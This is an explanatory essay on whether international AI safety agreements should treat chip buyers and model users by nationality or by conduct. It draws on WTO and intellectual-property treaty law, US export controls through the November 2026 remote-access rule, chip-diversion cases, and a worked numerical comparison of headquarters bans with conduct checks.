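# Nondiscrimination by nationality in international AI safety agreements

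## What equal treatment by nationality means

Two firms in the same Singapore business park order the same AI chips from the same American supplier. One firm's parent company is in California and the other's is in Singapore. The supplier needs a US government licence to ship to the Singaporean-owned firm, but only has to report the sale when it ships to the American-owned one.

The firms are hypothetical, but the rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, issued it as an interim regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Export controls are national rules that require a licence before goods, software or technology go to certain countries, persons or uses. The same arrangement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore's ministries responded that they were studying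 the details and talking to affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

Nondiscrimination by nationality is the principle that a state should not treat people, companies or products worse because of the country they come from. It bears on any international AI safety agreement, meaning a treaty or looser arrangement in which states accept common rules to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Such an agreement would have to settle who may buy the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power for AI, who may use frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and whose models evaluators test for dangerous abilities. Drafters can base each of these rules on nationality or on conduct, meaning what an applicant does or can show. Patent and trade lawyers have dealt with versions of that choice since the 1880s,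 and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Two duties and their treaties

Lawyers divide the principle into two duties. National treatment is the duty to treat foreigners, or foreign goods and services, no less favourably than one's own. Most-favoured-nation treatment, or MFN, is the duty to give every member state the best treatment one gives any other state. Japan would breach national treatment if it taxed Korean memory chips more heavily than Japanese ones, and MFN if it taxed them more heavily than Malaysian ones.

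The Paris Convention of 1883, which covers patents, trademarks and other industrial property, was the first treaty open to many states to require national treatment. Article 2 of the current text, published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives nationals of each member country the advantages that the other members' laws "now grant, or may hereafter grant" to their own nationals. A French inventor therefore has the same patent rights in Brazil as a Brazilian inventor. Brazil may not require the French applicant to live or have a business establishment there first, but it may require a local address for legal papers or a local agent.

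Equal treatment is a relative standard, so it does not by itself guarantee any minimum. A country that grants its own inventors no patents can deny them to foreigners without breaching national treatment. The Paris Convention adds some fixed rights, such as a right of priority, which gives anyone who files a patent application in one member country twelve months to file in the others and keep the benefit of the first filing date. Under an AI agreement, a state that bars its own citizens from a dangerous model could likewise bar foreigners without breaching national treatment, so an agreement that aims to guarantee some minimum of access has to specify that minimum.

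The Berne Convention (1886) gave authors a similar equality in copyright, but at certain points it allowed reciprocity, under which a state gives foreigners only as much as their home state gives in return. A 1978 treaty on new plant varieties also allowed reciprocity. UPOV, the intergovernmental union behind that treaty, later warned its members that the national treatment clause in the newer world trade rules on intellectual property would not. The difference matters for AI because reciprocity is a natural bargain to propose. A state might open its frontier models to its own citizens and to citizens of states that opened theirs, but to no one else. A strict national treatment clause would forbid this.

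The WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT), which 23 governments negotiated in 1947, applied both duties to products. Under the MFN duty in Article I:1, any "advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" that a member grants to a product "originating in or destined for any other country" must go "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from or for every other member. "Any other country" includes states outside the agreement, so a member that gives an outsider a better deal must give all members the same deal, though the outsider can claim nothing under the clause. MFN has large standing exceptions, mainly for customs unions, free trade areas and preferences for developing countries. Under the national treatment duty in Article III:4, imported products must receive "treatment no less favourable than that accorded to like products of national origin".

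When the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, two further agreements extended the duties beyond goods. The *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* covers services and the firms that supply them, with MFN in Article II and national treatment in Article XVII. MFN applies to all measures affecting trade in services, apart from exemptions that members have listed. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, national treatment applies only in sectors where a member has made a specific commitment. A state that has made no commitment on computing services, for example, may favour its own suppliers.

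The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), or TRIPS, again applies equal treatment to persons. Under Article 3, each member must protect the intellectual property of people and companies from other member states on terms "no less favourable" than those its own people and companies get. Article 4 adds a most-favoured-nation (MFN) duty, which the Paris Convention does not contain. Article 4 also exempts several kinds of advantage, including those that derive from general treaties on judicial assistance and those granted where the Berne Convention permits reciprocity.

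### Discrimination in form and in effect

A rule discriminates in form when nationality appears in its wording. The Jones Act, for example, reserves shipping routes inside the United States for American-built, American-crewed, US-flagged vessels. This discrimination was plain enough that the negotiators who revised the GATT in the 1990s wrote a special provision to exempt the Act, as the WTO Secretariat explains. The exemption for buyers in Singapore with US parent companies also discriminates in form.

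Discrimination in effect is harder to spot because the wording is neutral even though the burden falls along national lines. The leading dispute concerned licences for importing Latin American bananas. In the 1990s the European Communities gave some of these licences to traders who had previously marketed bananas from Europe or its former colonies. The rules didn't mention nationality, but those traders were mostly European. According to *MFN and the GATS*, the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's view that Article II of the GATS prohibits both forms of discrimination, though for different reasons. The panel read "no less favourable" to mean no less favourable conditions of competition, whether or not the rules were formally identical.

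A ruling on goods is closer to the Singapore case. In Canada–Autos (2000), the Appellate Body examined a duty exemption that Canada gave to a closed list of car manufacturers. Those companies could import duty-free from any country, but in practice they imported from their own affiliates in a few countries. The Appellate Body held that the exemption breached Article I:1 of the GATT because it in effect favored those countries.

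An AI agreement could produce the same result by accident. Suppose it gave quick approval for chips to any buyer with three years of licensed purchases. The text would name no country, but early buyers of advanced chips are concentrated in a few countries, so newcomers elsewhere would wait longer. The condition could still be reasonable, since a record of compliance is useful evidence about a buyer. But a drafter who wants equal treatment in substance has to consider who can meet the condition and whether newcomers have another way to prove they are reliable.

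### What makes two things "like"

Both duties require equal treatment only of things that are alike, so much of the argument in a dispute is about whether they are. For goods, WTO tribunals usually consider physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and customs classification. By those criteria, two identical chips are like products whoever buys them, because the buyer's trustworthiness is not a property of the chip. A state that wants to treat buyers differently would generally have to justify that under an exception, since it could not easily argue that the chips differ.

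Conditions that depend on a government's policy have generally failed in disputes over trade in goods. In 1952 a GATT panel ruled against Belgium, which had exempted goods from a levy on public purchases if the exporting country ran a family allowance system that met Belgian requirements. An exporter in a country without such a system could do nothing to qualify for the exemption.

For services, the comparison includes the supplier, so a government has more arguments available. The main case is Argentina–Financial Services, decided in 2016. Argentina had classed countries as "cooperative" or "non-cooperative" for tax purposes. According to White & Case's summary, a country was cooperative if it had an agreement with Argentina to exchange tax information and the exchange worked in practice, or if it had begun negotiating an agreement. Suppliers from non-cooperative countries faced eight burdens,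 including a withholding tax on interest and limits on access to Argentina's capital market. Panama complained, and after the panel had begun its work, Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list, although Panama had no such agreement and was not negotiating one.

The panel found that all eight measures breached the MFN duty. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because it thought the panel had erred in its analysis of likeness. According to Mondaq's report of the Appellate Body's analysis, services are like when they compete with one another, and a tribunal may presume likeness only if the state distinguishes exclusively by origin. Argentina had distinguished by tax cooperation, at least formally. Third World Network quotes the Appellate Body as taking "no view" on whether suppliers from cooperative and non-cooperative countries were like.

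Delimatsis and Hoekman, in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, accept the outcome but argue that the tribunal's reasoning was wrong. They say it made it too easy to argue that likeness depends on the rules in a supplier's home country, and so invited further litigation.

Argentina–Financial Services is the nearest precedent for a list of states with adequate safeguards, which an AI agreement might well use. Such a list sorts states by conduct but companies by nationality, so a careful company in an unlisted state gets the same treatment as a careless one. Panama's reclassification suggests that a list based on criteria can also change for reasons unrelated to them. After the ruling, a government could defend such a list for services by arguing that suppliers under different safeguards are not "like", but it is uncertain whether the defence would succeed.

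### What the duties do not cover

National treatment under the GATT does not help the Singaporean-owned firm in the business park. Article III protects imported products, once they have crossed the border, against worse treatment than local products. Chips leaving the United States for Singapore are exports, which other articles govern. Article I covers exports through the words "destined for", and Article XI bans most restrictions on exports other than duties and charges. Article I still fits the firm's complaint awkwardly, because it is about differences in treatment between chips going to one country and chips going to another, and both firms are in Singapore. It is much easier to frame a complaint that Singapore is treated worse than a country that needs no licence than a complaint about two owners in the same place.

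Article III would matter more for evaluation. If a member required imported robots to pass a safety test for their AI software but exempted similar local robots, the exporting country would have a straightforward claim. The article does not cover government procurement or subsidies to domestic producers, two of the main ways states support their own AI industries. Kim nevertheless argues in *Chip Security* that the American chip subsidies breach both Articles I and III. If so, the last defence would be the security exception, a clause for protecting essential security interests.

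Articles II and XVII of the GATS protect foreign services and foreign suppliers, so they normally do not protect a foreign customer whom an American supplier refuses access to a model over the internet. The customer's government might argue that its own firms need the model to supply their services, but that stretches the text. The GATS also applies only to measures by member states, so an AI company that decides for itself not to serve a country breaches no WTO duty, although the case changes if a government told it to.

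TRIPS protects people who already own rights in a technology, but it gives nobody a right to obtain the technology. A foreign company with a patent on a chip design can demand the same patent protection as a local company, but TRIPS gives foreign companies no right to buy the chip or to download a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). Article 7 mentions the transfer and dissemination of technology only as an aim to which intellectual property protection "should contribute". Article 66 obliges developed members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries, but no buyer can enforce that duty against a seller.

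Compulsory licences come closest to a right of access. Article 5 of the Paris Convention lets a state license others to use a patent that its owner has failed to work, from four years after filing or three years after the grant, whichever is later. The owner does not have to hand over know-how, though, and most of what a rival would want from a frontier laboratory is secret and unpatented.

The two duties are therefore more useful to an AI agreement as a model than as binding law. They bind states when a rule discriminates between destinations for chips, or when a state tests foreign products or services more harshly than its own, but they give most foreign buyers and users no legal claim. States that want equal treatment for those buyers and users would have to write it into the agreement and define whom it protects.

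### Four things called nationality

That definition is complicated because officials use "nationality" to mean four different things: a person's citizenship, a company's place of registration, the location of its ultimate parent's head office, and the place of delivery.

Suppose a company with its registration and offices in Singapore wants chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Its director is a Canadian citizen, and its ultimate parent has its head office in Shanghai. The company is Singaporean by registration and Chinese by its parent's head office, while its director is Canadian by citizenship and the transaction is Malaysian by place of delivery. Under current US rules, the Shanghai parent and the Malaysian address would each trigger a licence requirement. Under the GATT's MFN clause, only the Malaysian destination matters.

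The older treaties mostly use a company's real presence to decide whether it qualifies for equal treatment. Article 3 of the Paris Convention extends the convention's benefits to nationals of outside states who have "real and effective industrial or commercial establishments" in a member country, so a company can qualify even if its home state has not joined. The GATS generally requires a company to be organised under a member's law and to have substantive business operations in any member country. Where a company supplies services through a local branch or subsidiary, the test is instead who owns or controls it. Ownership means more than half of the equity, and control includes the power to name a majority of the directors. The GATT's article on goods in transit forbids distinctions based on a ship's flag, on origin or destination, or on any circumstance relating to ownership.

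A Hong Kong trading company can count as a Hong Kong national when it registers a trademark and as Chinese when it orders a chip. Hong Kong is a WTO member in its own right, as a separate customs territory, and a footnote to WTO rules on intellectual property treats anyone who is domiciled there or has a real and effective establishment there as its national. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule.

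Each test also has a weakness. A company can register a subsidiary abroad quickly and cheaply, so registration alone is a poor guide to who controls it. A parent company's head office is harder to move, but this test extends a government's suspicions of the parent's home state to the subsidiary. A delivery address shows where a chip is but not who uses it, because customers anywhere can rent its computing power over a network. The November rule therefore also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with head offices or ultimate parents in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

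## When nationality is a fair stand-in for risk

The November rule uses the location of a company's ultimate parent as a stand-in for what the company will do with computing power. Insurers do something similar when they charge young drivers more because they cannot watch each one drive. A licensing officer who refuses chips to every firm with a parent in a state under a US arms embargo reasons in much the same way. Whether the refusal is fair depends on how well the parent's location predicts harm, and on how difficult or expensive it would be to check for the harm directly.

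### The case for sorting by nationality

Officials worry most about governments as users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by saying that a state could use models trained on that much computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. If the threat is a state, then which state a company answers to is direct evidence of danger. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, make a similar case, arguing that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from getting chipmaking machinery critical to its military ambitions.

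*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model, and a university with defence ties also does ordinary research, so the finding is better evidence about the type of buyer than about the scale of the problem.

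A company's own intentions may not settle the matter either, because its government may be able to give it orders. The usual example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7, as read to a Canadian parliamentary committee and recorded by openparliament.ca, provides that "All organizations and citizens shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies". According to an analysis in Lawfare, the drafters' move from defence to offence is especially concerning. The law creates duties to help Beijing gather intelligence, and some of these duties extend to foreign companies operating in China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) describes an earlier law, from 2015, as requiring companies and citizens within China to assist the security agencies.

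A conduct check is poorly suited to this. A firm with a clean ten-year record can receive its first order tomorrow, and a licensing officer cannot tell from the record how the firm will respond.

Diversion, the rerouting of chips to buyers who could not get a licence, also clusters by place. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this large is still reason for suspicion. Kondi traced 50 smaller shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. An officer with a small staff therefore has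 good reason to check servers bound for Kuala Lumpur more closely than servers bound for Oslo.

Nationality is also easier to check than conduct. Anyone can usually look up a head office in minutes, whereas a conduct check takes inspectors, records of use and a cooperative buyer, and may still miss most of the misconduct it is meant to catch. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much diversion goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities detect about 25% of diversion, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

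One of its cases shows how an inspection can check the wrong thing. A broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site in person to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

Supporters of a nationality-based rule can also argue that wrongly approving a firm is worse than wrongly refusing one. A wrongly refused firm loses money and time, but if an officer approves a front for a weapons programme, nobody can take back what the programme learned.

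### What the stand-in misses

Most companies in any country are not fronts for a weapons programme, and BIS has in effect conceded this. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what customers see, because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent American chips in a foreign data centre to recommend products, but the data centre needs a licence before letting it train a large general model on them. Officials can evidently distinguish between uses by companies of the same embargoed nationality.

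The compulsion argument also applies to some companies that pass the headquarters test. In a companion bulletin, NCSC (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts, so an American company with engineers in Shanghai carries some of that risk. Other states can also give their firms orders. American cloud companies have to hand over data they store abroad when a US court issues a warrant for it, so a government in Paris or Brasília could make a milder version of the same argument about them.

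Buyers can also get round the test. Since November 2023, the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to companies with parents in embargoed states, wherever those companies are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the requirement into a broader rule in January 2025 and then declined to enforce that rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese AI firms meanwhile bought chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, and cites one unnamed source's guess that the total ran to hundreds of thousands. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the requirement still stood.

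A determined buyer can also hide who owns the purchasing company, as investigators suspect in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, or send people to use chips abroad. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, to build models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report. Renting computing power abroad was generally legal for Chinese customers at the time.

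Each time, officials have responded by looking further, from the delivery address to the parent company and then to whoever rents the machines. BIS now expects data centres, chip foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership by anyone in an embargoed state. This is a sensible way to counter evasion, but it removes much of the test's main practical advantage, because tracing the real owner of a shell company can take as much work as finding out what the company does.

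The third problem is that firms get no credit for good behaviour. A company that loses a sale because of where its parent is based cannot improve its position by tightening its security or opening its records, so it has little reason to pay for either. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece hostile to the law, describes the same effect on individuals, with foreign governments reacting to Article 7 by scrutinising all Chinese citizens and companies.

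A state that polices diversion can be in a similar position. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In October 2026 its officials intercepted $12.2 million of servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Three weeks later the United States put Malaysia under the new licence requirement. Singapore's government responded to the same rule by saying that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used their association with it to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Washington can point out that the $12.2 million Malaysia intercepted is a tiny fraction of the gap that Juniewicz found. But the licence requirement also covers the Malaysian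 importers who obeyed the permit rules.

### A thousand customers

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Nothing in this example is an estimate of how firms from any country behave.

A hypothetical supplier of computing power has 1,000 customers. One hundred have ultimate parent companies in embargoed states, and 20 of those customers would misuse the compute. Of the other 900, 18 would. A customer in the embargoed group is therefore ten times as likely to misuse it (20% against 2%), but nearly half of the 38 misusers are in the other group because that group is nine times as large.

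A headquarters ban stops 20 of the 38 misusers and refuses 80 honest firms. A conduct check that catches 80% of misusers, whoever owns them, and wrongly flags 5% of honest firms would stop about 30 misusers (80% of 38) and refuse about 48 honest firms (5% of 962). It would do better on both counts. If half of the 20 misusers in the embargoed group buy through a firm based elsewhere, the ban stops only 10 of the 38 and still refuses 80 honest firms.

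The result depends on the assumptions, and the table changes them one or two at a time.

| Assumption changed | Ban: misusers stopped | Ban: honest firms refused | Check: misusers stopped | Check: honest firms refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 30 | 48 |
| Half of the 20 buy through a firm based elsewhere | 10 | 80 | 30 | 48 |
| Check catches only 25% of misusers | 20 | 80 | 10 | 48 |
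| Both of the above | 10 | 80 | 10 | 48 |
| Check wrongly flags 10% of honest firms | 20 | 80 | 30 | 96 |
| Only 5 of the other 900 would misuse compute | 20 | 80 | 20 | 49 |

The check's detection rate matters most. The ban stops 20 misusers, so the check has to catch at least 20 of 38, or about 53%, to match it. At 25%, the rate that Epoch AI assumed for chip smuggling, the check stops about half as many misusers as the ban. If half of the embargoed misusers evade the ban, the two rules stop about the same number at that detection rate, and the check refuses fewer honest firms.

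Epoch AI's 25% is only a loose guide to how well a check before the sale would work. It covers what journalists and prosecutors discover afterwards, and Epoch AI notes that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier deals. Such a check might therefore do worse, but it might do better if the buyer had to accept inspections and share records to get the chips.

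The example also assumes that the check catches all misusers equally well. A buyer backed by a government will probably hide better than an ordinary fraudster. If the check caught only 30% of the 20 misusers in the embargoed group but still caught 80% of the misusers outside it, it would stop about 20 in total, no more than the ban would.

The comparison also depends on how much harm each misuser does. If each of the 20 causes *w* times as much harm as each of the 18, the ban prevents 20*w* units of harm and the check prevents 16*w* + 14.4, so the ban prevents more once *w* passes 3.6. Someone who thinks a military programme is ten times as dangerous as a criminal gang can accept every number in the first row and still choose the ban.

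A supplier could also use both rules, banning the 100 and checking the 900. It would then stop about 34 misusers and refuse about 124 honest firms. Compared with using the check alone, it would stop four more misusers and refuse 76 more honest firms, or 19 for each extra misuser stopped. That may be justified where the harm is catastrophic, but it is hard to defend for ordinary fraud.

### Preventing harm and keeping a lead

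In the example, turning away an honest firm counts as a harm. That is right if the aim is to prevent accidents and misuse, which are risks with every developer. A model that its makers cannot control is as dangerous in California as in Hangzhou, and a criminal can rent computing power in any country. An agreement with this aim has reason to base its rules on conduct, and to use nationality only where conduct is too hard to observe.

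A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival in AI would count the 80 refusals as successes. An honest rival firm with good security and a profitable product narrows the lead just as a dishonest one does, and perhaps faster. Checking firms' conduct could not serve this aim, because the rival's firms could pass the check.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue openly for American leadership in AI, which they see as itself the safety policy. They expect that agreements will "never bind illiberal nations", that states will cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that any limits the United States accepts will help others to catch up. They also doubt that anyone could verify compliance, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which competing states and companies would be unlikely to grant.

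Their point about verification is serious for anyone drafting a conduct-based rule, because it implies that the detection rate will be low. The claim that leadership produces safety is weaker. It holds only if the leader is careful, and carefulness is a matter of conduct. It also gives other states no reason to sign, since only one side can hold the lead. Neutral wording cannot change that. A clause that allowed large new data centres only in states that already had several would preserve today's ranking.

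Governments often pursue both aims, preventing harm and keeping a lead, with one measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, first explains the rule by calling the United States the global leader in the field, then turns to national security. Morrison Foerster describes the longer trend in American controls as an effort to deny companies based in China the compute for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". Denying compute for civilian purposes fits the aim of keeping a lead much better than the aim of preventing harm. The exemption for recommender systems, however, suggests that keeping a lead is not the only aim, since a government that wanted only to slow Chinese companies would have little reason to help their online shops.

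Even the November rule's list of dangers mixes acts that are harmful whoever does them with acts that worry one state when its adversary does them. Helping someone build a biological weapon is the first kind. Designing better conventional weapons is the second, since the American government does this itself and BIS treats it as a danger when an adversary does it. That position is understandable for one state, but a treaty among many states cannot adopt it as a common standard, because each member would have a different adversary in mind. One way to tell whether a rule is meant to improve safety or to keep a lead over a rival is to ask whether the government would still want it if the rival's firms met every safety requirement. If it would, the rule is meant to keep the lead, and it belongs in national law or an alliance, where governments can state that aim.

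### A test for nationality-based rules

Someone drafting or judging a nationality-based rule can put three questions to it:

1. What is the harm, in a sentence that names no country?
2. Could a national of the favoured state cause it?
3. Could a foreign firm clear itself by proof?

If nobody can write the sentence, the aim is probably to secure a lead. If the answer to the second question is yes, the rule will miss part of the harm and also needs to check the conduct of favoured nationals. If the answer to the third is yes, a flat refusal is harsher than necessary.

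Location is a fair stand-in for risk in a rule against placing large clusters of advanced chips inside an embargoed state, provided that the rule applies to everyone. The danger is that the government there seizes the chips or orders their owner to use them for weapons work. The rule should cover American owners too, because they would face the same orders, and NCSC warns that Chinese laws already give the authorities wider grounds to control data that American firms hold in China. A foreign owner could hardly prove that it would withstand an order, and outside inspectors might never get in to check.

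Nationality is a worse stand-in for risk in the exemption for American-owned buyers in Singapore. The harm is that chips reach a military under embargo, and Americans can cause that. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice accuses a US citizen, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two citizens of Taiwan of conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China. Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The alleged scheme accounts for about half the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. The case shows that an American head office is poor proof of reliability, though not that American buyers are unreliable, since the three worked on the selling side.

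The third question depends partly on design, because a firm can sometimes prove that it is unable to do harm even when it cannot prove that it would never try. For example, a Chinese-owned company that rents computing time in Singapore could let the operator keep control of the machines and record what runs on them. A promise to refuse an order from Beijing would be weaker evidence, since nobody can test it in advance.

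American practice offers an imperfect model. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials handle applications to sell certain chips to China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials now judge each case instead of presuming refusal. One condition for approval is that the buyer demonstrate adequate security procedures, but the others do not concern the buyer's security. An independent laboratory must test the chip's performance, and the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not use up factory capacity they need. A Chinese buyer could therefore meet the security condition and still be denied the chips because American customers wanted them.

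## Who may buy AI chips: rules by country and by company headquarters

The January 2026 policy on sales to China sets out how officials judge licence applications. An exporter has to apply only if the chip is powerful enough and its destination, buyer or use requires a licence. Nationality can matter for destination, buyer and use, but it doesn't mean the same thing for each.

### How an American chip control works

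BIS's list of controlled goods puts AI chips under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The strictest category begins at 4,800. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon, which stops manufacturers from avoiding the higher threshold by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The H100 has about 19 TPP per square millimetre. These thresholds are the same for every buyer.

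The next factor is the destination country, which BIS sorts into groups. Group D:5 consists of the states under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries, including Saudi Arabia, that concern the US for other security reasons or because of missile programmes. Exporting advanced chips to any of the three groups requires a licence, except for a few close partners.

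The licence requirement also applies to a buyer anywhere in the world if its head office, or its ultimate parent's, is in Macau or a D:5 state, or if it is on the Entity List. The Entity List is BIS's register of companies and organisations that need licences for goods other buyers can often get without one.

Officials review some licence applications with a presumption of approval, some case by case, and some with a presumption of denial, which usually blocks the sale. Exports to two countries can therefore both need licences but have very different chances of approval, so comparing how a control treats two states requires reading the review policy as well as the country list.

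Most of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a distributor can ship it from there to Singapore. The United States regulates such sales through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made chip above the performance line if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose major equipment derives from American technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so the rule covers nearly all such chips, whoever designed them. For example, a Korean company that designs its own AI chip and makes it in Korea would need an American licence to sell it in Shanghai.

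The foreign direct product rule at first covered chips bound for China, and BIS later extended it to the whole world. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope. Most other national controls cover only a country's own exports, so governments can use them to discriminate only among their own customers. The foreign direct product rule also lets the United States decide who may buy from Taiwanese and Korean factories.

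### From October 2022 to May 2026

BIS issued the first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send China these chips or the equipment to make them, and they depended almost entirely on the place of delivery. One clause instead covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, who needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. Some American engineers at Chinese firms stopped work within days.

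The 2022 chip threshold also depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, in China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that criterion, adopted the density test and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries. It also introduced the headquarters test for buyers whose parent companies are in embargoed states. BIS said both rounds of controls aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

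The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious attempt to set chip access by country. Issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it divided countries into three tiers. The top tier, which had almost unrestricted access, held the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. The bottom tier held Macau and the embargoed states. All other countries were in the middle tier, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members, so Poland and Portugal faced limits that Germany and Spain did not.

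Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on security and export controls. Some sales did not count towards the cap. A company headquartered in a middle-tier country could apply for a separate allowance if it met American security standards, and by the end of 2027 that allowance would have reached about 320,000 H100s per country. Cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a single authorisation covering most of the world if they kept at least three quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier.

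The Diffusion Rule therefore let firms qualify for authorisation by proving their security, but the authorisation they could get depended on where they were headquartered. An American cloud company and a Malaysian one with identical security could not get the same authorisation. The rule never took practical effect. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments.

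The January 2026 policy for China instead began with the product, covering chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200. Besides the conditions on testing and American supply, the Federal Register text limits total shipments of each product to China and Macau to 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. If 400,000 of a given chip were shipped to American customers, buyers in China and Macau could receive at most 200,000 in total. The limit depends on American demand rather than on how Chinese buyers behave, though a separate condition requires each buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

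The guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, but it left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy chips in Malaysia could still rent them there. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to an official opinion of 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Under that opinion, providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, so export controls didn't stop data centres from serving customers who could not legally receive the same chips.

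### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule in force since 19 November as a "logical extension of existing controls". The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term.

The simpler half is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS justifies by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. A state's conduct can worsen its position, but the rule's summary sets no standard that one of the five could meet to be removed from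 the list.

Buyers with an American head office or ultimate parent are exempt, but the exemption comes with a reporting duty. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports by the exempt companies, whereas Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports or transfers the chips. A regulator who wants to know what happens to the chips would need the buyer's reports as well, since an exporter knows only what it delivered.

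The other half of the rule is the worldwide control on chips for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, embargoed states or Macau. It applies above 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have a TPP of up to about 40,000, so around 300 of them reach the same line.

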